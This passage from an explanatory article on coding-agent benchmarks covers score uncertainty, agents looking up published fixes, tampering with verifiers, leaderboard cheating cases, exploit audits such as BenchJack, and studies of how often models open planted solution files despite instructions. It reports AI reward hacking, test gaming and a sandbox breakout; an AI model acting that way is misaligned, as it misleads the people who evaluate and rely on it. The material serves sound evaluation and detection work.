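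Luck on these 66 tasks affects such a score, and so does the choice of tasks, which may happen to suit the agent.

Suppose an agent always solves 33 of the tasks, never solves 11, and solves the other 22 half the time. Its true average is 66.7%. If *p* is its success rate on a task, the variance of a single trial is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for the 22 uncertain tasks and zero for the rest. The average over all 66 tasks, *W*, is 0.083. With *t* trials per task, the standard error, or typical size of the chance error, on these 66 tasks is

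√(*W* ÷ (66 × *t*)).

For three trials this is 2.05 points. A 95% margin is 1.96 times as wide, or about 4 points either way. (If every task had the same success rate of 66.7%, the margin would be 6.6 points, because the result of every trial would then be uncertain.)

To estimate how the agent would do on new tasks, the calculation also needs *B*, the variance of the success rates between tasks, which is 0.139 here. The standard error becomes

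√((*B* + *W* ÷ *t*) ÷ 66).

| Trials per task | 95% margin on the same 66 tasks | 95% margin for new tasks of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±4.0 points | ±9.8 points |
| 5 | ±3.1 points | ±9.5 points |
| 50 | ±1.0 point | ±9.0 points |

More trials make the score on these tasks more precise but barely improve the estimate of performance on new tasks. Improving that estimate requires more tasks, and halving its margin of error takes about four times as many. Even this calculation is optimistic, because it treats the 66 tasks as a random sample of terminal work. Volunteers and companies proposed the tasks, and reviewers kept those that were difficult to solve and easy to check.

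The gap between two agents' scores carries the uncertainty of both. If each score has a margin of error of 4 points on the same tasks, the gap has a margin of 4 × √2, or about 5.7 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro's three-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra is well within that margin, so another set of runs could easily reverse the order.

For new tasks, the margin for the gap between the two agents' scores is about 9 points if the correlation between their success rates across tasks is 0.7. Combining the two 9.8-point margins as if they were independent would give about 14, which is too wide because agents tend to fail the same tasks, so differences in task difficulty partly cancel out in the gap.

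Detecting a small improvement takes many runs. For the usual standard of evidence (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real gain), the number of runs each agent needs is about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² ÷ *d*²,

where *s* is the standard deviation between runs and *d* is the true difference. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a two-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes nine runs per agent and a one-point gain takes 36. The agent in the example above has a larger standard deviation, 3.6 points, because Terminal-Bench 4.0 has fewer tasks. Detecting a two-point gain would take about 50 runs. At the cost of Opus 5.5's leaderboard entry, $4,700 for five runs, that comes to roughly $47,000 per agent.

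On the official leaderboard, Opus 5.5 scores 64.8% ± 3.1 points. Snorkel AI attributes the margin to run-to-run variation on its page for version 4.0, but describes the margins for version 2.0 as 95% confidence intervals. Both descriptions fit the numbers if the interval covers only chance variation between runs of the same tasks. The example agent, whose score is close to Opus 5.5's, would also have a margin of 3.1 points with five trials per task. A margin for new tasks would be about three times as wide.

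The margins also don't depend on the pass rate alone. Grok 4.5 and Sonnet 5 both score 12.4%, but their margins are 2.6 and 3.1 points. This difference is consistent with a calculation that accounts for how each agent's passes are spread over the tasks.

The printed margin doesn't account for the choice of tasks, differences in hardware, a poorly matched harness, faulty tests, or a company running its agent several times and submitting the best result. On version 2.0, the top two entries scored 84.7% ± 2.1 and 84.5% ± 2.6, which is no evidence that the first is better. Snorkel AI is therefore too generous in saying that "the rank order is real" in the top ten, though it adds that the gaps are smaller than they look. On version 4.0, Opus 5.5's three-point lead over Sonnet 5.5 could also be luck, but its 6.6-point lead over GPT-6 Astra is probably real on these tasks.

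### Consistency

Suppose agents E and F both score 80%. E always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the others, while F has an 80% chance of solving any given task on each attempt. Someone picks a task at random and has each agent attempt it five times.

| | Agent E | Agent F |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on a single attempt | 80% | 80% |
| Succeeds at least once in five | 80% | 99.97% |
| Succeeds all five times | 80% | 33% |

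F's chance of five successes in a row is 0.8⁵, or 33%. Its chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%. E gets the same result every time, so its figures never change.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If *p* is the success rate on a task, pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* over all tasks, and pass^k is the average of *p*^*k*. With one attempt, both equal the ordinary pass rate, which is why leaderboards often label their scores pass@1.

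The true *p* is unknown, so researchers estimate both measures from a limited number of trials. If an agent passes *c* of *m* trials on a task, the estimate of pass^k is the share of possible groups of *k* trials that contain only passes. If it passes eight of ten trials, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only passes, so pass^5 is 22%. Every group of five contains at least one pass, because there are only two failures, so pass@5 is 100%. Computing 0.8⁵ instead would give 33% for pass^5, but this method overestimates on average because it treats a rate estimated from ten trials as exact.

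Real agents fall between E and F. Devstral-2, the strongest model in Bjarnason and colleagues' study, solved 63.5% of tasks on a single attempt in their own harness, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. If it had been equally likely to solve every task, the last two figures would have been about 99% and 10%, so it was closer to E. DeepSWE-preview was less consistent in the other harness. It solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%.

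Two agents with the same best result can also differ greatly in reliability. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, describes a task on which Claude Opus and Qwen both reached a best score of 0.80, but Qwen couldn't repeat that score reliably. On another task, one agent's scores ranged from 0 to 0.679 across runs, although the software started in the same state each time.

Whether pass@k or pass^k is more useful depends on how people use the agent. If a programmer can easily check each result, pass@k is useful, because they can ask for five solutions and keep one that works. Without a reliable check, they may not know which one to keep. For a job that runs every night without supervision, such as updating a program's dependencies, pass^k is closer to what the owner needs to know.

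Neither measure gives the chance of completing five different tasks. If someone picks five unrelated tasks at random, E and F each have a 33% chance of solving all of them. E's advantage is that it is predictable, so its users can learn which tasks to do themselves.

Artificial Analysis uses pass^5 for AA-AnalystAgent, its data analysis test, but pass@1 for Terminal-Bench. It couldn't calculate pass^5 from its current Terminal-Bench runs, which have only three trials per task. The official leaderboard has five trials per task, which is enough for a rough estimate, though a single failure would reduce a task's result from 100% to zero.

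## Agents that look up the answer

An agent can pass a task without solving it by finding someone else's solution during the trial. This is easiest on benchmarks built from old bugs, where it can add more than ten points to a score.

### Why the answers are within reach

SWE-bench gives agents a copy of a project from before its developers fixed an issue, but their fix is still on the internet.

The most obvious place for an agent to find the answer is the public web, which has the project's current code, its later releases and often a discussion of the bug. An agent can also look in the project's version-control history, which records every change to the code. If the benchmark's makers copied the project after the bug was fixed and reverted only the visible files, the history in the container still includes the fix. Agents have also found published copies of a benchmark, including its hidden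 tests and reference solutions.

Some leaks are harder for benchmark designers to foresee. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing software documentation, disguised where its tasks came from, but in an early version 31% of runs still retrieved the original change from the web. Another 6% copied from other agents' earlier trajectories because the agents shared a computer.

A model may also recall a fix from its training data, as OpenAI found for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tested this by revealing each task's description piece by piece to a model that had no access to the project's code. Human experts checked whether the model's answers contained details it hadn't yet seen. Every model tested could recall parts of the fix or the tests for more than 18% of the tasks.

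Memorised and retrieved answers need different remedies. Cutting off internet access doesn't remove answers the model has memorised. Tasks written after the model's training has ended can't have been memorised, but the agent can still look up the answers if they are online. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, point out that retrieval is a property of a single run, not of the benchmark. A benchmark's makers therefore can't promise that a score is free of retrieved answers. Whoever reports the score has to say what the agent could access and whether anyone checked the trajectories.

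### Cursor's audit

Jain's 2026 study for the code editor company Cursor, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, used an AI model to audit 731 trajectories of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. The auditor received the task description and the full trajectory, but not the pass/fail result. It classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved the fix instead of working it out. In 57% of all trajectories, successful or not, the agent found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it searched the project's history for the fix and used it.

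Agents sometimes searched for an existing solution because something in the container suggested there was one. One task came from a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed in the container, but that copy already included the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem, so it started searching for the solution.

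Jain then reran the benchmark with the project's history removed and network access limited to an approved list of sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a percentage point. The drops on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, were smaller but still varied by model.

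| Model and effort setting | Standard access | Restricted access | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, maximum | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Opus 4.7, maximum | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Opus 4.6, maximum | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.6 by almost 15 points with standard access and by six with restricted access. Restricting access also moves Composer 2.5 from just ahead of all five GPT configurations on Jain's list to behind all of them.

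The GPT models lost between 1.1 and 3.8 points. Opus 4.8 also lost only 3.8 points at the "high" effort setting, so the difference between companies is less clear than it appears in the table. The biggest drops came at Opus 4.8's two highest settings, where a model works longest on each task and presumably has more time to search.

### What the drop measures

If 63% of Opus 4.8's 87.1% score came from attempts that retrieved the fix, those attempts account for about 55 points. The score fell by only 14 points when retrieval became much harder, so Opus 4.8 could apparently have solved most of those tasks itself. The 63% figure therefore probably overstates how much of the score was undeserved.

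Retrieval raises a score only on tasks that the agent would otherwise fail. If *p* is the share of tasks that it solves unaided and *f* is the share of the remaining tasks that it passes by looking up the answer, then

gain from retrieval = (1 − *p*) × *f*.

If *p* is the restricted score, Opus 4.8 failed 27% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks, and retrieval turned 14.1 points of those failures into passes, so *f* is about 0.52. Composer 2.5 failed 46%, and retrieval turned 20.7 points into passes, so its *f* is 0.45. Composer's score dropped more under restriction because it had more failures that retrieval could turn into passes, not because it was better at finding answers.

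This calculation assumes that the restrictions removed only copied answers, which isn't quite true. An agent without the web also loses documentation, the source code of other libraries and reports of similar bugs. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026), which bans web access in its own tests, acknowledges that some task descriptions link to pages or images the agent can't open. Jain's setup also deleted the whole project history, including the years before the bug, which a programmer might read to find out why someone wrote a puzzling line of code.

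Opus 4.6's score barely dropped under the same restrictions, which suggests that the tasks rarely require that kind of help. But newer models may use documentation more, so part of their drop could still come from losing legitimate help. Removing only the later history and blocking only pages that contain the fix would better separate that loss from the effect of losing access to the fix, but someone would have to find all those pages.

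The restricted score can also be too high, because the approved sites supply software packages and a newer release of the project may contain the fix. If agents found any answers there, the true effect of retrieval is larger than the drop in score.

Jain mentions other reasons for caution. Cursor's copies of the tasks predated an update in which SWE-bench's maintainers removed later changes from the project histories, so a current copy would leak less through those histories. Agents also tried to look up answers more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping. Jain gives no error rate for the auditor, so the 63% is less certain than the score drops, which don't depend on judging trajectories.

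Cursor also has a commercial interest here. Its model competes with Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's own. But the study probably wasn't intended only to discredit rivals. Cursor's Composer 2.5 had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro of any model in the study, and Jain says that Cursor doesn't consider the model's standard score reliable.

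### Why other audits found much less, or more

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had looked for the same behaviour in late 2025 and found very little. CAISI calls the problem solution contamination, which means that an agent solves a task with information that the evaluation's designers didn't intend it to have and that it wouldn't have in the situation the evaluation imitates. CAISI used language models to search its old trajectories, then had people check each apparent success.

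On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with one attempt per task, CAISI found two cases in which OpenAI's o3 succeeded after reading a newer version of the code. It found none for the other four models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Opus 4 looked at later changes in some projects' histories, but never at the fix for the bug it was working on. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, GPT-5 found a published answer or walkthrough three times and o3 once. Agents also found one challenge's answer in a settings file, where someone had left it by accident.

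CAISI warns that its search may have missed cases, but that could hardly explain the difference between two successes in 498 attempts and Jain's 63%. A more likely reason is that the tests used different models. CAISI tested models from 2025, and its parent standards agency, NIST (2025), expected the problem to grow if more capable models also became better at finding ways to cheat. Jain's results for successive Claude models fit that prediction.

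More capable models don't always look up more answers. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared harnesses on SWE-bench Verified and audited its early runs, in which agents could use the web. DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the fix in 312 of 439 trials, or 71%. Claude models did so in only 4 of 445, even though they were newer than the Claude models that Jain tested. A company may be able to train its models not to look up answers, but differences in prompts could also explain much of the contrast. When *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) gave four Qwen models explicit instructions about the version-control system, all four scored higher on SWE-Bench Pro.

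In Liu and Han's audit, DeepSeek and Qwen agents passed 96% of the trials in which they fetched the fix and 71% of those in which they never used the network. The agents chose when to search, so the 25-point difference doesn't measure how much retrieval helped. They may have searched mostly on hard tasks, in which case the benefit was larger than 25 points.

*GameLogicBench* (2026) avoids this difficulty by running the same agents with and without network access. It tested five combinations of model and harness on 20 tasks drawn from open-source game projects. Four of the five retrieved the original source code when they had network access, and all four scored higher with access than without. With so few tasks, the size of each gain is uncertain, but the direction agrees with Jain's result.

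Counting lookups can give a different impression from measuring their effect on scores. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve, the company behind the rival benchmark DeepSWE, found that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had read the answer in the project's history in more than 12% of the SWE-Bench Pro attempts it reviewed. Jain found that Opus 4.6 scored less than a point lower when that history was removed. Both results can be correct if Opus 4.6 mostly looked up fixes it could have written itself, or if it behaved differently in the two companies' harnesses.

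### When a search is a fault

Human engineers routinely search the web for documentation, similar bugs and short pieces of code to copy, and employers expect them to. If a library's developers have already fixed a bug, installing the new version is usually better than writing another fix, so an agent that finds the existing fix has done good work.

If an agent passed a benchmark by finding finished repairs online, its score may not predict how well it will handle a bug that nobody has fixed. For example, if a company's payment software starts charging some customers twice, the engineers can search the web for advice, but they won't find the finished repair there because the code is private and the bug is new.

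Angulo and colleagues similarly count access to an answer as contamination only if it lets the model reach the score without the ability that the score is supposed to show. The same search could therefore be a fault on a test of bug fixing but a success on a test of research skills. The rule is sensible, but it requires benchmark makers to say exactly what they are testing, and many cases remain hard to judge.

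Adams and colleagues at Poolside give two examples from Terminal-Bench 2.0. In one task, the agent has to work out a player's moves from a video of the text adventure Zork. GPT-5.4 searched a speedrunning website for the moves, which would have spared it from reading the video. In a task about path tracing, a method of rendering images, another agent found a small published program that had inspired the task but wasn't the solution. The researchers decline to call the second case cheating, because relating a problem to one already solved is an important engineering skill.

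*ProgramBench* (2026) shows that AI judges can disagree about whether looking something up is cheating. In each task, an agent gets a working program and its documentation and has to write new code that behaves the same way. During one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the source code of other libraries that the original program used. Five of nine AI judges called this cheating, and four said it was fine because the code belonged to other projects. On another task, the model read the original program's public documentation online, which four judges called cheating and five did not.

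### Open or restricted internet

The Terminal-Bench team kept internet access open for version 3.0, arguing that agents show their abilities best with all their tools. The team instructs agents not to look online for solutions or task-specific hints. Its announcement calls this instruction "surprisingly effective" but gives no figures. Adams and colleagues report that the Harbor team saw reward hacking drop drastically on version 2.0 after adding such an instruction. Poolside tried one on SWE-Bench Pro with a version of its model that was especially prone to looking up answers, and the model did so less often but didn't stop.

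ProgramBench gave four models open internet access and told them not to look for the original source code. A majority of the nine judges still found cheating in 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT 5 mini. Most violations were source code lookups. The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of tasks for the Claude and Gemini models, so ProgramBench decided to block internet access instead of relying on detection.

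These results may be consistent with Terminal-Bench's. Every ProgramBench task has a complete answer in a public project, and an agent can often identify the project from the program's help text. Most Terminal-Bench tasks don't come from public projects in this way, so an agent that ignores the instruction has less to find. The instruction may work well on Terminal-Bench but be a poor choice for SWE-bench.

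Even an effective instruction can distort rankings, because an agent that disobeys it may outscore one that obeys for that reason alone. Angulo and colleagues don't count instructions as a safeguard, because the evaluation would then depend on the tested model obeying them. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* is more favourable to instructions, provided that someone enforces them by checking trajectories. Terminal-Bench does check, and gives a score of zero to trials in which its judge finds a copied solution. An explicit rule against searching also makes that penalty fairer, since without one an agent could reasonably treat the web as one of its tools.

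Several organisations prefer to block network access during coding benchmarks. Epoch AI blocks it on SWE-bench Verified and removes only the repository history that came after the bug report. CAISI used to allow internet access so that agents could install packages, but now runs its coding evaluations fully offline. It still permits package installation and some approved sites for hacking challenges, because it had seen agents use the internet legitimately there, for example to read reference guides.

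Partial blocks are less dependable. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, hides the project history and blocks GitHub, where most of these projects keep their code. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* warns that stronger models may find ways around these measures. When Poolside's agents lost access to GitHub, they looked elsewhere, including in web archives and package collections. The block also interfered with the benchmark's own software, which needed GitHub to install packages and run the tests.

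Some benchmarks can't be run on a closed network. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* turned the internet off for its SWE-bench tests but left it on for Terminal-Bench 2, because some of the tasks need it. Isolation can also fail. Angulo and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which models taking a hacking test, with some safety measures deliberately relaxed, broke out of their isolated environment and into other companies' systems.

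The different policies make published scores hard to compare. CAISI learned that other evaluators were running SWE-bench Verified without internet access only by reading their trajectories, because the benchmark's documentation didn't specify a preferred setting. On SWE-Bench Pro, the choice of policy changed Opus 4.8's score by 14 points and Composer 2.5's by almost 21, more than most of the harness differences that companies advertise. Publishing both an open and a restricted score would show readers how much depends on access, at roughly the cost of running the benchmark twice.

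## Tampering with the grading, and how it is detected

Unlike agents that copy a published fix, some agents pass by interfering with the verifier, for example by editing the tests or writing their own result into the file that records the reward. A safer verifier helps against this kind of reward hacking but does little against submitters who give their agent the answers, because an agent that already has the right answer can pass any test.

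### Cheating on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard

In September 2025, OpenBlock Labs submitted a score for its harness, OB-1, that would have taken first place on Terminal-Bench 1.0. The Terminal-Bench team then noticed that OpenBlock had set a 30-minute limit for every task, although most tasks allowed only five minutes. This lengthened the limit for 75 tasks, shortened it for three and left two unchanged. OpenBlock said it hadn't known this was against the rules, and the team believed OpenBlock had acted in good faith. The team took the score down until OpenBlock had rerun OB-1 with the correct limits. By the next day, OB-1 was first again without the extra time.

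OB-1's second case was more serious. It was in first place on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in March 2026 when Monk Z (2026) examined an archived copy of its software for *How to Achieve #1 on Terminal Bench*, a post written as a mock guide for other developers. Monk Z develops a competing agent. According to Terminal-Bench, OB-1's program contained solutions to the tasks, encrypted so that anyone looking through its files could not read them. The Terminal-Bench team removed the entry, and OpenBlock apologised publicly.

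The team also removed Pilot, a harness from QuantFlow that uploaded each task's tests when it set up the agent. QuantFlow said it had accidentally left the upload in when adapting its own automatic testing code for the official submission. The team invited QuantFlow to resubmit.

ForgeCode's agent starts each task by writing a file of notes for itself. In several trials, it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in those notes. The team changed those trials' scores to zero but left the entry up, presumably because it attributed this to the agent and not the submitter. The team's statement includes no explanation from ForgeCode.

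QuantFlow's explanation is plausible, since automatic testing code normally copies tests around. But the score is unreliable either way, because an agent that has the tests can check its work against them. Intent seems to matter mainly for whether the team lets a company back in, which it decides case by case.

Adam Stein and colleagues used Meerkat, a tool that searches large collections of trajectories for violations, to find cheating in the top three Terminal-Bench 2 entries. They suggest that coding agents may have introduced some of the cheating while helping developers build their harnesses. A developer who asks an agent to raise a benchmark score, and doesn't read all the code it writes, could unknowingly submit a harness containing cheats.

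A high score can also alert a developer that the model is cheating. A programmer who writes as jumploops built a harness around GPT-5.6 Sol and reached 94% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, more than six points above the best score in Snorkel AI's list. *Sol loves to cheat* (jumploops, 2026) reports that the programmer then discovered the model had started to cheat.

### What an auditor can exploit

BenchJack is an auditing system that directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark. The agent works out how the benchmark grades its tasks, looks for flaws, and writes a program that tries to get the highest score without doing the work. Wang, Li and colleagues ran it on ten popular agent benchmarks (*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, 2026). It found 219 flaws and reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten, including Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, without solving any tasks.

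The researchers required each attack to run through the benchmark's normal entry point with a plain agent, using only information and actions available to a model during a trial. They excluded attacks that needed the submitter to do anything.

Most flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark, and the benchmark-wide flaws explain the near-perfect scores. In the 89-task version of Terminal-Bench that the researchers audited, the tests ran in the same container the agent had worked in, so any change the agent made there could affect the tests. SWE-bench Verified accepted test results that the submitted code could influence.

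The existence of an exploit doesn't show that any agent used it to earn a published score. BenchJack studies the grading code solely to beat it, whereas an ordinary agent usually can't see that code and has a task to complete. Confirming that a particular score was earned this way requires finding the exploit in the agent's trajectories.

Agents also find fewer shortcuts when they know less about the verifier. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) tested three leading models that were told to pass 1,860 terminal tasks through shortcuts, without seeing the verifier's code. At least one model did so on 22% of the tasks. According to an AI judge, a quarter of the models' passing attempts solved the task properly despite the instructions to cheat. Leaderboard agents don't receive such instructions, so the 22% only measures what is possible.

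Wang and colleagues also had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped nearly all the original attacks, but BenchJack then found new ones, and Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified remained highly vulnerable. On four benchmarks with sounder designs, the share of tasks that BenchJack could exploit fell below 10% within three rounds of attack and repair. It fell to zero on two of them, WebArena and OSWorld, which test agents on websites and desktop computers, though a stronger attacker might still find exploits in those two.

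### Keeping the agent away from its verifier

The researchers concluded that patches can't secure a benchmark whose agent and verifier share an environment. Its makers have to run the two in separate environments, as Terminal-Bench has done since version 3.0.

Separate containers don't prevent all tampering, because some tasks ask for a program that the verifier has to run. The agent's code then runs in the second container and could interfere with the grading there. In version 4.1, the verifier runs such code as an untrusted user in a separate process, which limits what the code can access.

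According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, the company moved its scores to the new version by regrading the saved output of each attempt. It kept the 4.0 result if the new verifier couldn't grade the output or if the change came from variation between verifier runs. The second exception implies that some verifiers can grade identical work differently, which adds a little noise even when nobody cheats.

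Stricter isolation needn't make the tasks harder for honest agents. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a study of tool-using agents, simple changes to the environment cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points (87.7% in relative terms) without lowering the success rate. This implies the exploit rate fell from about 6.5% to 0.8%.

Terminal-Bench's task review also includes an agent that tries to cheat. This catches obvious vulnerabilities but can't guarantee that a task is secure. Version 2.0 went through similar testing before its release.

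### Reviewing every pass

After the OB-1, Pilot and ForgeCode cases, Terminal-Bench required submitters to provide the trajectory of every passing trial. An AI judge reads each one, and submitters can challenge its findings. Automatic checks look for altered settings, and the team relies on outsiders to find what these methods miss.

Public trajectories let people check past submissions for problems discovered later. NIST points out that when people found that SWE-bench's project histories contained later fixes, they could review the stored trajectories to see how much the leak had affected the leaderboard.

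However, a trajectory records only what happened during the trial. If a harness had the answers built in, the trajectory might show a correct solution with little sign of where it came from. An examiner may then need the harness's code, which companies often keep secret. The team also promised to publish its judge so that submitters could check their own entries first, but a dishonest submitter could use it to revise a harness until the judge no longer flagged it.

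Artificial Analysis turns these reviews into a figure for each agent:

reward-hacking rate = passes later changed to zero ÷ all attempts.

If an agent makes 198 attempts and the review cancels ten of its passes, the rate is 5.1%. The rate doesn't count cheating on attempts that failed anyway. The company publishes a rate only after it has reviewed every passing attempt.

On Terminal-Bench 4.1, the judge is Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, which the Terminal-Bench team also uses. The judge cancels a pass if the agent manipulated the grading, copied the reference solution or reported a value it never computed. An agent may read documentation. It may also search for the solution, as long as it doesn't find it and then does the work itself.

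The same 5% cheating rate can represent different shares of an agent's passes. An agent whose score is 65% after review cheated in one of every 14 of its original passes, while one whose score is 10% cheated in one of every three. Rates from different benchmarks aren't comparable, because the checks differ. On FrontierCode-AA, a test of changes to open-source projects, an automatic scanner first looks for clear violations and sends only doubtful cases to a judge.

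### How often agents cheat when they can

Gray Swan, an AI security company, tests agents in 25 private scenarios that give them opportunities to cheat. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, lists cheating rates from early December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. But Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives 8.0% for another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, so a model's developer is a poor predictor of its cheating rate. These rates also don't measure how much of a Terminal-Bench score is undeserved, because Gray Swan's tasks are different from Terminal-Bench's.

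Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, measured cheating on Terminal-Bench 2.1 without a judge. For each of the 89 tasks, they put a folder with the reference solution and the tests into the agent's container and used software to record any access to those files. They then varied the instructions. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent accessed the files.

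| Model | No added instruction | General warning not to exploit flaws | Told not to open solution or test files | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The general warning is the most realistic instruction, since benchmark makers can forbid cheating but can't describe a flaw they don't know about. It roughly halved the rate for four of the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files more often with the warning than without it, and in one run concluded that using the reference solution was "valid problem-solving". A more specific ban can also leave loopholes. GLM-5.2, told not to read the folder, reasoned in one run that it could still execute the scripts inside.

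Roth and colleagues call their rates a lower bound on reward hacking because the software can't detect other kinds of cheating. That is true of cheating in general, but the rates may overstate how many passes were undeserved, because an agent that opened the files might have solved the task without them. The folder's readme explained what the files were for but contained no rule against opening them, so some agents with no added instruction may just have been exploring. In one such run, Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them. The user would have known where the solution came from, but the benchmark would still have recorded an ordinary pass.

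Two other evaluations produce very different cheating rates. ImpossibleBench changes the tests to contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by disobeying them. EvilGenie (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) uses 154 hard programming-contest problems and leaves the tests where the agent can read or edit them. Roth and colleagues ran both on four models, all of theirs except Gemini. The four cheated on 78% to 100% of the ImpossibleBench tasks but at most 2% of the EvilGenie tasks. GLM-5.2 cheated most often of the four on the planted files and least often on ImpossibleBench. A low rate on one of these evaluations is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour on another.

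EvilGenie's original results also suggest that faulty tests encourage cheating. On the 145 problems with sound tests, Codex with GPT-5 hardcoded expected answers in 0.7% of cases, Claude Code with Sonnet 4 in 2.1%, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro in none. Another nine problems had tests that contradicted the problem or rejected some valid answers, and the three agents hardcoded answers on four, three and two of these, respectively. Nine problems are too few for a precise rate, but a likely reason for the difference is that an honest solution to such a problem may have almost no chance of passing.

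### How reliable the detectors are

Gabor and colleagues checked three ways of detecting cheating against human review. One method kept some tests hidden and flagged any solution that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Of the nine solutions it flagged on the sound problems, only two were clear cheating. Three were rough shortcuts that worked for some inputs, and four were honest attempts that missed an unusual case or ran too slowly. Three other shortcut solutions passed every test, including the hidden ones.

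An AI judge did much better in clear cases, and hidden tests added little to it. But people reviewed only 27 cases, nearly all of which an automatic method had flagged, and spot-checked the rest. The study would probably have missed any kind of cheating that all the methods missed.

Harbor's *rewardhackbench* is a larger test of judges, with 1,000 labelled trials from Terminal-Bench 2. GPT-5.4 mini in Codex caught 466 of 467 cases in which the harness was responsible for the cheating and 366 of 370 in which the model was. It wrongly flagged two of the 158 trials that contained no cheating.

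These results look nearly perfect partly because more than 80% of the trials contain cheating. Suppose an agent on a real leaderboard has 200 passes and cheated in four of them. A judge with the same error rates would catch about four and wrongly flag two or three of the other 196, so nearly 40% of its flags would be wrong. The rate of wrong flags among honest trials is also uncertain, because two errors in 158 trials are compatible with a true rate between about 0.2% and 4.5%. A person should therefore review the flagged trials before anyone concludes that an agent cheated.

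### What detection errors do to a ranking

Suppose agents G and H each make 330 attempts, as on the official Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard. G passes 200 honestly, while H passes 190 honestly and 20 by cheating.

| Review | Agent G | Agent H |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6% | 63.6% |
| Perfect judge | 60.6% | 57.6% |
| Judge misses half of H's cheating | 60.6% | 60.6% |
| Judge catches all of it but wrongly cancels ten of G's passes | 57.6% | 57.6% |

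Without a review, H leads by three points because it cheated. G moves ahead only if a judge catches more than half of H's cheating. G also loses that lead if the judge wrongly flags ten of its honest passes (5%) as cheating.

False accusations have little effect on the ranking if they affect all agents equally. At the error rate in Harbor's test, G and H would each lose between 0.7 and 0.8 points. The ranking is more likely to change if the judge falsely accuses one agent more often because of its habits. For instance, an agent that often consults websites gives the judge more actions to misread than one that works entirely from memory.

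Cancelling one trial by mistake lowers an agent's score by 0.3 points, but wrongly deciding that a submitter cheated removes the whole entry. A finding of cheating therefore calls for much stronger evidence, such as the solutions in OB-1's program or the tests in Pilot's setup.

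## Code that passes the tests but would be rejected in review

Even if judges caught every cheat, some of the code that passed honestly would be of little use to the people who asked for it, because the project would reject it. In most software projects, a programmer proposes a change as a pull request, and a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reads it and decides whether to merge it into the main code. Maintainers care about things that tests rarely cover, such as whether the next person will understand the code.

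### METR's maintainer study

In a March 2026 study, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured how often maintainers would reject code that passes the tests. It asked four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to review patches that AI agents had written for the benchmark, as they would any other pull request. Two of them work on scikit-learn, a machine learning library, and the other two on Sphinx, which builds documentation, and pytest, a testing tool. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

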